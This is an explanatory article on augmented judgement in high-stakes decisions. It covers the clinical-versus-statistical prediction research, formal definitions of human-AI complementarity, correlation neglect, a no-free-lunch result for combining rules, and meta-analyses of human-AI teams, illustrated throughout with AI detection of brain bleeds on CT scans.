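# Augmented judgement: how people and algorithms can share the reasoning and the responsibility in high-stakes decisions

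## Background: from contests between experts and formulas to joint decisions

Augmented judgement is a decision that a person makes after taking a model's output into account. A model here is any algorithm that gives a prediction, score or recommendation about a case, from a points table that a clerk adds up by hand to a modern AI system. The decision-maker is the person with formal authority over the decision, such as a doctor, judge or welfare caseworker. Engineers often call the underlying design philosophy augmented intelligence. *Augmented Intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, reserves that term for systems in which a human makes the final decision, and traces the idea to William Ross Ashby's cybernetics in the 1950s and Douglas Engelbart's 1962 framework for "augmenting human intellect".

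In an older research tradition, psychologists treated experts and formulas as rivals and tested which predicted better on the same cases. Alongside this work, a view developed that the two are complementary because each has knowledge the other lacks. The phrase "shared cognitive responsibility" came into use with that view, but it has no settled definition.

### A head scan and a flag

A radiologist in an emergency department reads CT scans of the head, looking for bleeding inside the skull. A model processes each scan as it arrives and flags the suspicious ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a typical arrangement in which the model issues alerts and reorders the worklist on its own, while the radiologist keeps authority over interpreting the scan, changing and signing the report, and escalating the case.

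A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact, here the probability that a scan shows a bleed. A recommendation turns the estimate into a suggested action, such as reading this scan first. A decision commits someone, as when the radiologist signs a report and other doctors act on it. Much information can be lost between these steps. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested two versions of a Siemens model at a hospital in Würzburg. The early version shows the radiologist only "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The later one adds a confidence score between 50% and 100%. The team tried a series of cutoffs and settled on 60%. Every scan below that cutoff went to a human as a possible bleed.

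The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the scan doesn't show. Let *p* be the probability of bleeding, *M* the harm from missing a bleed and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should raise the alarm when the chance of bleeding is above 5%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. Two hospitals that weigh these harms differently could therefore accept the same prediction for the same scan and reasonably make different decisions.

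A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on a scan with no bleed, and a false negative is a bleed that goes unflagged. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of error on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The first reader was usually a radiologist in training. The model in the table is the best of the three products, made by the company Aidoc.

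| Järlevi and colleagues | Bleeds found | Bleeds missed (false negatives) | False alarms (false positives) | Scans correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 152 | 24 | 21 | 3,705 |
| Best model | 159 | 17 | 39 | 3,687 |

The model found 90.3% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and the first reader found 86.4%, a gap too small to rule out chance. The model left 99.0% of the clean scans unflagged (its specificity), compared with 99.4% for the first reader.

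How likely a flag is to be right depends on the base rate as well as on those percentages. The base rate is how common bleeding is among the patients scanned, which was 4.5% in Stockholm and 10.6% in Würzburg. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial systems and found a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. Among 1,000 patients at the Stockholm base rate, a model with those rates would flag about 40 of the 45 with a bleed and about 47 of the 955 without one, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. At the Würzburg base rate, more than two-thirds of its flags would be right, and in a group where one patient in a hundred bleeds, about one in six would be. Small differences in specificity also matter a great deal. Aidoc's product, with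 a specificity of 99.0%, was right in 80% of its flags in Stockholm despite the low base rate.

A model is calibrated when about 30% of the scans to which it gives a 30% chance of bleeding do show bleeding, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated model can still be useless. If it gave every Stockholm patient a 4.5% chance, the overall rate in that group, it would be perfectly calibrated across the group but would not help distinguish patients with a bleed from those without. A percentage on a screen also may not be a calibrated probability. The Würzburg confidence score combines a calibrated score with a separate measure of the model's internal uncertainty, so a displayed 90% does not by itself mean that nine in ten such scans contain a bleed.

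A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm that is hard to reverse and falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Diagnosing bleeding in the skull meets all three conditions. Tombach and colleagues cite death rates of up to 40% within 30 days, particularly when diagnosis or treatment is late. Järlevi and colleagues point out that a repeat scan or longer observation resolves most false alarms, but an older patient can be severely harmed if doctors withhold blood-thinning drugs because of a bleed that isn't there. The patient bears the risks of both missed bleeds and false alarms, and usually hasn't chosen the radiologist or the software.

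### The contest

The rivalry between experts and formulas took its classic form in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether one should combine a given set of facts about a person by thinking them over, perhaps in a case conference, or by applying a fixed rule such as an equation or a table. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making that question central to applied psychology.

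The earliest comparison dates from 1928. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois and simply counted, for each, how many of 21 factors were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude score and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these plus further tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview, but they only matched the equation for female students and did worse than it for male students.

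In 1954 Meehl found about 20 studies that compared informal judgement with a formula, and informal judgement was not clearly better in any of them. Grove and Meehl later counted the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were roughly equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. Here "clearly" means a gap of about the size of 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The 8 studies that favoured the clinicians had no field or profession in common.

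This is strong evidence about experts working without the formula, but it does not show how they would do after seeing the formula's answer, because the studies in the count compared the two methods separately. Clinicians made a similar point when they objected that they used both methods and that the two complemented each other. Grove and Meehl dismissed this objection. They argued that if an equation predicts an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so it has to know which method tends to be right.

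That answer is sound when two verdicts conflict and nothing further can be done, but often something can. Two numerical forecasts can be averaged, and the average may be better than either. A flag on a head scan can prompt the radiologist to re-examine a part of the image that got too little attention the first time, so that the final reading is based on more information than the first. Grove and Meehl were happy for a formula to include a skilled clinician's rating among its inputs. They objected to leaving the final weighing of all the inputs to unaided impression.

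Researchers still run such contests. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* reports that, on 2,153 head scans, the residents found 96.4% of bleeds and the software 84.0%. The study treated the attending radiologist's diagnosis as correct, so any bleed that the software caught and the attending missed would have counted as a false alarm. In the Stockholm data, the best model found slightly more bleeds than the first readers. Together, the results suggest that the winner depends on the product, the readers and the hospital.

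### Combination

The idea of a partnership has a separate origin, in computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close coupling of people and computers in which each would do what the other did badly. He had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He thought machines could take over that preparation. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle situations that were each very unlikely but together too common to ignore.

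In the essay, Licklider expected computers to have a clearly secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching, the work that the head-scan model now does. He also conceded that machines might in time outdo the human brain at most of its functions. He saw the partnership as temporary and declined to guess whether it would last 10 years or 500. His case for it therefore rested on the difference between human and machine abilities at a given time, which can shrink or reverse.

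Business forecasting provided evidence that combining human judgement with a model could improve predictions. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. In all five, a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. The paper also assessed a rule of thumb that gives the model and the manager equal weight.

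This finding supports the claim that managers had knowledge the models lacked, but it does not support letting managers overrule a model whenever they see fit. A fixed half-and-half average is itself a formula, with the manager's forecast as one of its inputs, so Meehl could have accepted it without changing his position. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines economic forecasters, whose position is closer to the radiologist's because they adjust a model's output by judgement and then publish the result. Their adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions.

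### A dispute that has moved

Few people now claim that unaided intuition forecasts more accurately than models in every domain. Critics of models now focus on how organisations use the forecasts. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak (2026) accepts that AI can improve predictions but argues that it often makes organisations less rational. On this account, rationality includes being able to ask whether a target is the right one and whether the usual categories fit the case.

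Jemielniak describes several ways in which that capacity erodes. A model needs a measurable target, which may be a poor proxy for the goal. One widely used American health-care algorithm measured medical need by past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients at the same level of illness, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. Models also leave out the circumstances of a case, as when a welfare system asks a homeless applicant for a fixed address. Staff begin to follow the output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. Jemielniak argues that people eventually stop examining their own premises, because they are less likely to question an answer that looks precise.

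The same thing could happen in the radiologist's department. The model looks only for bleeding, while the radiologist has to assess the whole scan. If staff start to assume that an unflagged scan is normal, the department will have replaced its real goal with a narrower one, even though the model's accuracy on bleeding could keep rising.

In *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply in the same journal issue, Przegalinska (2026) accepts that these failures are real. She objects to measuring AI against an ideal of wise human judgement, because human institutions seldom meet that standard. Human organisations also suppress awkward questions, she argues, and did so long before AI; one of her examples is the institutional culture behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. She sees the health-care case as a reason to choose better targets and to audit for bias. She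 treats whether people and models together do better than people alone as an empirical question, and finds the evidence mixed.

Przegalinska is right about the baseline. The realistic alternative to a model is an ordinary professional or committee with a modest record at prediction, and the literature that Meehl began is the best support for her position. Jemielniak's documented failures show that the mechanisms exist, but not how often they outweigh the gains. He is still right that measuring accuracy on a target cannot reveal whether an organisation has picked the wrong one.

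### Accuracy, justification and responsibility

Disputes of this kind often mix up questions that need separate answers. One is whether the person and the model together make fewer or less serious mistakes than the better of them would alone. In the Stockholm data, eight bleeds were missed by both radiologists who read the scan but caught by at least one of the three models, so a gain is at least possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether radiologists would make use of such catches in practice.

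Another question is whether a particular decision-maker, given what they know, is justified in relying on the model in the case at hand. Good average results do not settle this. Regulators in Europe and the United States had cleared all three products in the Stockholm study, yet two of them found fewer than two-thirds of the bleeds. A radiologist who trusted one of those two because it was cleared might have had a respectable reason and still received poor advice. Another radiologist might follow a far better product without ever asking how it performs on local patients.

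Responsibility concerns who has to answer for the decision and who bears the consequences if it goes wrong. Suppose that a radiologist relies on a model with an excellent local record, that the pair is more accurate than either alone, and that a patient dies of a bleed that both missed. The reliance may have been reasonable, but someone still owes the family an explanation. Jemielniak notes that blame often lands on a person who had the formal power to override the system but lacked the time or information to use it. Responsibility can also be clear where people and models work together badly. A radiologist's signature on the report can make it clear who answers for the reading, even in a department where radiologists' changes to the model's output do more harm than good.

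## When a person and a model together can beat the better of the two

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than the better of the two would do alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it using a loss, a number that measures how far a set of answers fell short of the truth. Take a batch of cases whose true answers have since come to light. Work out the loss for the person's unaided answers, for the model's answers, and for the answers of the pair, meaning those the person gave after seeing the model's output. The pair achieved complementarity on that batch if

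loss of the pair < the smaller of (loss of the person alone, loss of the model alone).

The loss can be a plain count of errors, a count that weights a missed bleed more heavily than a false alarm, or the squared distance between an estimate and the true value. A person and a model together can beat the better of the two on one of these measures but not on another.

Augmentation is a weaker condition than complementarity, since it requires only that the pair's loss be below that of the person alone. A hospital that will keep a radiologist on every scan regardless may care mainly about augmentation. If it could let the model clear some scans by itself, it also needs to know about complementarity, because if the pair does worse than the model alone, the radiologist's involvement is reducing accuracy.

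### Where the gain comes from

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In one, radiologists read knee MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the model's answer, which is slight augmentation but not complementarity, because the model alone was right 80% of the time. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions with help from a real product. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with the model's answer, which is complementarity, because the model alone was right only 73% of the time.

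For yes-or-no decisions, the difference between these results depends on how people handle disagreements with the model. Suppose the person keeps every answer on which they and the model agree. The pair's answers then differ from the model's only where the person overruled it, so the pair beats the model only if most of those overrulings are correct. Likewise, the pair's answers differ from the person's own only where the person switched to the model's answer, so the pair beats the person alone only if most of those switches are correct. Campagner and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

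The knee radiologists met only one of these conditions. When they switched to the model's answer, they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times. When they kept their own answer against the model's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The endoscopists met both. They were right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched, and right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they kept their own answer. Clinicians in both studies sometimes dropped an answer that they and the model shared, but too rarely to change either result.

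This accounting shows where the gain comes from but doesn't explain how a person could tell when to override the model. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the definition of complementarity also has limits. Nobody can check whether it is met until the true answers are known, so it can't guide the decision at hand. It is also purely relative. A pair that is right 55% of the time achieves complementarity if its members score 52% and 53% alone, though no hospital should use such a pair. An average gain can hide a loss for one group of patients, and the definition doesn't account for the size of the gain or the extra time it took.

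### Two weak flags and a rare disease

A person and a model together can only do better than either alone if each has information the other lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people to illustrate how much this can matter. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't.

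Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease and 999,000 do not. The doctor flags 700 of the ill and 9,990 of the healthy, so a person with the doctor's flag has only about a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of the model's flag. Suppose the two rely on different evidence, so their errors are independent. Then 490 of the ill (70% of 700) get both flags, but only about 100 of the healthy (1% of 9,990) do. A person with both flags therefore has about an 83% chance of being ill.

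If treatment makes sense only when illness is more likely than not, neither the doctor's judgement nor the model's prediction alone would justify treating anyone, and all 1,000 ill people would go untreated. A doctor who treated everyone with two flags would reach 490 of them and give about 100 unnecessary treatments, reducing the number of errors from 1,000 to about 610.

A model's accuracy on its own can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person. Amin and colleagues compare the value a model adds to what someone already knows with its value to someone who knows nothing about the case. They prove that the ratio of the first to the second can be anything from zero upwards. It is close to zero when an expert and a model pick up the same things from the same X-ray.

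The doctor's 83% is correct only if the doctor's and the model's errors are independent. Suppose instead that some harmless condition looks like the disease to both, so that the model also flags half of the healthy people whom the doctor wrongly flagged. Each still has a false positive rate of 1%. But 4,995 healthy people and the same 490 ill people now have both flags, so a person with two flags has only about a 9% chance of being ill. A doctor who still assumed an 83% chance would order almost 5,000 unnecessary treatments and do far worse than with no model. The mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

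### New information minus misuse

Amin and colleagues turn the contrast between these two cases into a theorem:

gain from assistance = value of the model's new information − cost of misusing it.

The gain is the loss of the person alone minus the loss of the pair. The value of the new information is how much the loss would fall if the person combined the model's output with their own evidence perfectly. The loss from misuse is the average distance between the person's actual decisions and those a perfect reasoner would make with the same inputs. When the loss from misuse is larger than the value of the new information, the person would have done better without the model.

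Squared error is the easiest case in which to see why the terms subtract. A perfect reasoner's estimate still contains some error, but the available evidence can't predict that error, or the reasoner would have corrected for it. A person who departs from the perfect estimate does so using the same evidence, so the departure is unrelated to the reasoner's error, and its average square adds to the average squared error. The result holds for Bregman losses, a family of measures that includes squared error and the logarithmic loss often used to score probabilities. It does not hold in this form for a plain count of right and wrong answers, and it assumes that the unaided person makes the best possible use of their own evidence.

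The theorem compares the pair with the person alone, so it is about augmentation. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the model alone when the gain from the person's additional knowledge exceeds the loss from misuse. Complementarity therefore requires the loss from misuse to be smaller than both the gain from what the model adds to the person's knowledge and the gain from what the person adds to the model's. A better model can make complementarity harder to achieve, because the person has less to add as the model takes in more of the relevant evidence, while the person's mistakes in combining their knowledge with the model's may do as much harm as before.

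### Measuring overlap

To put numbers on this, Amin and colleagues treat the evidence about a case as a large pool of small clues. Each clue indicates the true answer with some error, and the errors are independent. The person and the model each have some of the clues, and each one's estimate is the average of the clues it has. In the head-scan example, the radiologist and the model might both estimate the volume of a bleed. They share many clues because they use the same images, but the radiologist may also know how the patient fell, and the model may detect faint patterns learned from thousands of earlier scans.

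The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. In this framework it grows in proportion to the number of clues, so someone with twice as many clues has twice the precision. The overlap coefficient, written *λ*, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has:

*λ* = (clues that both have) / (clues that the model has).

At an overlap of 0, everything the model contributes is new to the person. At an overlap of 1, none of it is. If *h* is the precision of the person's evidence and *m* is the precision of the model's, the incremental precision that the model offers is

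(1 − *λ*)² / (1/*m* − *λ*²/*h*).

A perfect reasoner adds this to the precision they already have. The total also includes the precision of the prior, which is what anyone would know about the case before seeing any clues. The expected squared error is then 1 divided by the total.

In the simplest case, the prior, the person and the model all have a precision of 1. The person alone and the model alone each have a total precision of 2, and so a loss of 0.50. If the overlap is 0.9, the incremental precision is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.053. Even a perfect reasoner who sees both estimates only reduces the loss to 1 / 2.053, or about 0.487.

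A person who neglects the correlation adds up all three precisions as if they were separate, believes the total to be 3, and weights the two estimates accordingly. Amin and colleagues show that this person's true loss is

1/*T* + 2*λm*/*T*²,

where *T* is the believed total. Here that comes to 1/3 + 1.8/9, or about 0.533, which is worse than either party alone. In the terms of the theorem, the model's new information was worth about 0.013 and misuse cost about 0.046.

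| Overlap | Either party alone | Both estimates, perfect reasoner | Both estimates, correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

A person who completely ignores the correlation still does better than either party alone when the overlap is below 0.75, but does worse when it is above that.

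Suppose a radiologist's reading of a scan puts the volume of a bleed 2 units above average. Because the reading's errors vary as much as bleed volumes do, the best estimate is only 1 unit above average. The model then also reports 2 units above average. At an overlap of 0.9, its report adds almost no information because it is based mostly on the same clues, and a perfect reasoner would raise the estimate only to about 1.03. A radiologist who treats the report as independent confirmation raises it to 1.33. On average, such overreactions add more error than the model's small amount of new information removes.

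If the person and the model have ten clues each and share nine, anyone who could see all eleven distinct clues would reach a loss of about 0.476. The perfect reasoner reaches only about 0.487, because the model reports one blended estimate and doesn't show which part of it is new. Amin and colleagues suggest that interfaces could separate new information from redundant information, mainly to reduce correlation neglect. These losses suggest that doing so would help even people who don't have that bias.

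### What happens as models improve

Amin and colleagues next hold the overlap fixed and let the model improve. They hold it fixed because a model that gains clues at random from a stable pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions. They treat overlap as a feature of a field of work, but say it could change if models gained new kinds of input, such as a new sensor, or if people focused on different clues.

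When a person neglects correlation, the results fall into three patterns. In the table below, the prior again has the same precision as the person's evidence, and the model's precision is given as a multiple of the person's. The table uses the overlaps that Amin and colleagues plot.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
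| Intermediate (0.67) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is low, even a weak model helps, and the pair does best until the model is much more accurate than the person. When overlap is intermediate, adding a weak model makes the pair less accurate than the person alone, because the model offers too little new information to make up for the double-counting. The pair is then best only within a narrow range of model accuracy. When overlap is high, the pair is never best, and the best choice is whichever of the two is more accurate.

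In all three patterns, the model alone eventually outperforms the person and model together. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as models improve unless people get better at using them. They attribute this to people misusing the model, because a perfect reasoner who sees both estimates never does worse than the model alone. With anything that reduced correlation neglect, such as training or a better interface, the model would have to be more capable before it overtook the pair.

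The exact thresholds hold only if the clues are normally distributed and accuracy is measured by squared error. The conclusion also assumes that the overlap stays fixed at some level above zero, since at zero overlap neglecting correlation does no harm and the pair always beats the better of the two. Finally, it assumes that people keep making the same mistake however long they work with the model.

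Automation is inevitable in this framework only if the model also has access to enough of the evidence. At an overlap of 0.45, the model overtakes the pair once its precision is 1.55 times the person's. But it may lack access to some clues, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. If the clues it can use amount to only 1.3 times the person's evidence, it never reaches that threshold, and the pair stays ahead even though the person never learns.

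### Do people really double-count?

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same six researchers (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) test the framework's account of human error. They extend it to yes-or-no decisions and add a second fault, giving the model too much or too little weight. The two faults can partly cancel out. Someone who neglects correlation but otherwise gives the model its due weight is at risk of harm from a weak model whenever the overlap is above 0.5. If the same person gives the model only half that weight, the risk starts at 0.75, because they double-count less. But a strong model then needs less of an advantage to outperform the pair. At an overlap of 0.5, it does so with 1.41 times the person's capability instead of 1.62 times.

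Kong and colleagues then estimated both faults from an earlier experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in maths, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but were not enough to determine how much of the overlap the workers took into account. The workers' main fault was distrust, as they gave the models' information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Workers who saw GPT-4o's answers got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. Workers who saw Llama's answers did about as well as Llama alone.

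In this experiment, people did worse than the better model mostly because they gave it too little weight. That weakens the case for correlation neglect as a general explanation of why pairs fall short. The result is weaker evidence about radiology, where the person and the model look at the same image and their information probably overlaps much more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors in which professional radiologists made both mistakes, giving the model's predictions too little weight and ignoring how much those predictions depended on evidence the radiologists already had.

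Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The likely reason is that workers could also judge the reasoning in the model's reply, which was not part of the rule, and that this mattered more when the model was weak.

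### The No Free Lunch theorem

If people are bad at combining evidence, they might use a fixed rule instead, such as the half-and-half average that Blattberg and Hoch tested on business forecasts. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such rule has a useful guarantee for yes-or-no decisions.

In this set-up, two or more parties each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A party on its own answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%. A rule combines the parties' answers using only their probabilities, and always returns the same answer for the same probabilities. Performance is the share of answers that are correct. The parties' errors can be related in any way.

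Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible setting. This is a weaker requirement than complementarity, which means beating the most accurate party. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same party each time, except possibly when another party is completely certain. A rule may also break exact 50–50 ties either way, which doesn't affect accuracy. Averaging the probabilities, following the more confident party and taking a majority vote are all unreliable, because each can do worse than every party it draws on.

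The proof is a recipe for building such a setting. Applied to the averaging of a radiologist's and a model's probabilities, it yields cases like these 240 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no bleed | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 30 | no bleed | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 20 | bleed | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 20 | bleed | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 70 | bleed | 100% | 70% | 85% |
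| 70 | bleed | 70% | 100% | 85% |

The radiologist and the model are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives 50 scans a 40% chance of showing a bleed, and 20 of them do. The radiologist makes 50 errors, 30 false alarms and 20 missed bleeds, and so does the model. Averaging their probabilities produces 60 errors, because the average is just above 50% on every clean scan.

A probability that is right on average can still be wrong once someone else's opinion is known. For example, 70% of the scans to which the radiologist gives a 70% chance of a bleed might show one, while none of those to which the model also gives 40% do. Calibration describes each party separately, so knowing that both are calibrated isn't enough to work out the chance of a bleed when they give two particular, different probabilities.

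Certainty is the exception. If a calibrated party gives a probability of 100%, the answer is yes every time, whatever anyone else thinks. A rule that follows the radiologist except where the model is certain would catch the 20 bleeds that the radiologist misses here, and would make 30 errors instead of 50. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest putting one party in charge and having the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. But the guarantee does not extend to a party that is 95% or even 99% sure, and radiologists and models can rarely justify complete certainty on a hard scan.

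A much broader way around the theorem is to learn how the two parties' errors occur together. Suppose the department had kept both probabilities for past scans along with the final diagnoses. Its records would show that whenever one party gave 40% and the other 70%, there was no bleed. A rule based on this would get all 240 scans right. It would not be safe everywhere, because at another hospital the same two numbers could always go with a bleed. But the theorem applies to rules that must work at every hospital, and this one needs to work only where the records were kept. Methods that learn from past cases when to rely on which party succeed for the same reason. Another way around the theorem is for the two parties to make independent errors. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more accurate than any one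 of them. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a model make independent errors, especially when they look at the same scan.

The theorem is about what a simple rule can guarantee, so it does not show that such a rule will usually fail. It also applies only when performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers. On the same 240 scans, averaging the probabilities gives a mean squared error of 0.104, compared with 0.138 for each party alone, so averaging beats both parties on squared error even though it gets fewer answers right than either. With squared error, an average can never do worse than the less accurate party, which makes Blattberg and Hoch's results with averaged forecasts less surprising. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when there are more than two possible answers.

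The theorem also does not cover a radiologist who sees the model's flag and takes a second look at the scan, because the radiologist is then using the image as well as the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues base their account of complementarity on this freedom to treat each case on its own details. Still, the theorem offers an explanation that does not depend on human bias for why many experiments found no complementarity. Someone who sees a model's probability but has no record of how its errors relate to their own faces much the same limits as the rules that the theorem rules out.

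### How much does one have to know?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a decision-maker with partial knowledge of a model. They know how accurate their own judgement is and how closely the model's predictions follow it, which they can easily measure by running the model on many cases. They know only a minimum for how closely the predictions follow the truth. The paper seeks a way of using the model that is sometimes better than ignoring it and never worse, for any model quality consistent with what they know. This guarantees augmentation, which is a lower bar than complementarity.

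A decision-maker who knows the full joint pattern of their own judgements, the model's predictions and the outcomes can gain from any model whose predictions add useful information to their own. Without that knowledge, whether a gain is guaranteed depends on how the two parties' errors are related. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the decision-maker can still be sure of reducing squared error. They do this by finding the part of the model's prediction that their own judgement would not have led them to expect, and moving a cautious distance towards it. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the gain is guaranteed only when the model's minimum quality and the person's own error are together large enough to outweigh the error they share, so a skilled person, whose own error is small, has the least room for such a gain.

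Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and GPT-5 models in two sets of forecasts. On general questions about future events, it was 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. On the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. They also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious answer, to correct for likely human errors or to look for factors that others might have missed. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the prompt to argue against the obvious answer, used on the social science experiments, made the correlation negative. In that case, the cautious method lowered squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

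## What experiments find when people and models decide together

On average, people do better with a model's help than without it, but the person and the model together do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found this by pooling experiments from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI (models that produce text or images). The papers supplied 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing people who had a model's help with people who did not.

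Some of the experiments measured accuracy, and others measured speed or creative quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the spread of scores:

*g* = *c* × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

The factor *c* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. A positive *g* means the pair did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

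On average, the experiments found augmentation: people working with a model did better than people working alone, with a pooled *g* of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of about 5 points. The experiments did not find complementarity on average, because the combination did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone. The pooled *g* for that comparison was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), which would be a loss of 3 or 4 points on the same exam.

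Far less evidence supports the second figure. Researchers also tested the model alone in only 54 of the 451 experiments, which left 171 effect sizes for that comparison. The two figures therefore cover different sets of experiments, which may differ in other ways too. The baseline is also slightly too high when the person and the model perform about equally well, because chance helps determine which appears better. The shortfall shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results.

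The estimated gain over unaided people may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The shortfall showed no clear pattern of this kind.

In both comparisons, more than 90% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance differences in who took part. The averages therefore predict poorly how any particular radiology department would fare, but they show that a department cannot assume complementarity just because the radiologist and the model are both good.

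### How the 2026 analysis worked

AI agents did most of the reviewing, following a plan the researchers registered in advance. The agents started from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, followed citations in both directions, and collected 15,495 records. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full papers, kept 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The process repeats on a schedule, so the estimates change as new papers appear.

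Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, in what they describe as a sanity check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked its own samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even after finding no errors in a sample of 30, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

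An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, done without such a pipeline, gives better grounds for confidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Almost none of these studies appear in the newer analysis, and most used older kinds of AI. Again, people and AI together did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

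### Which of the two is stronger

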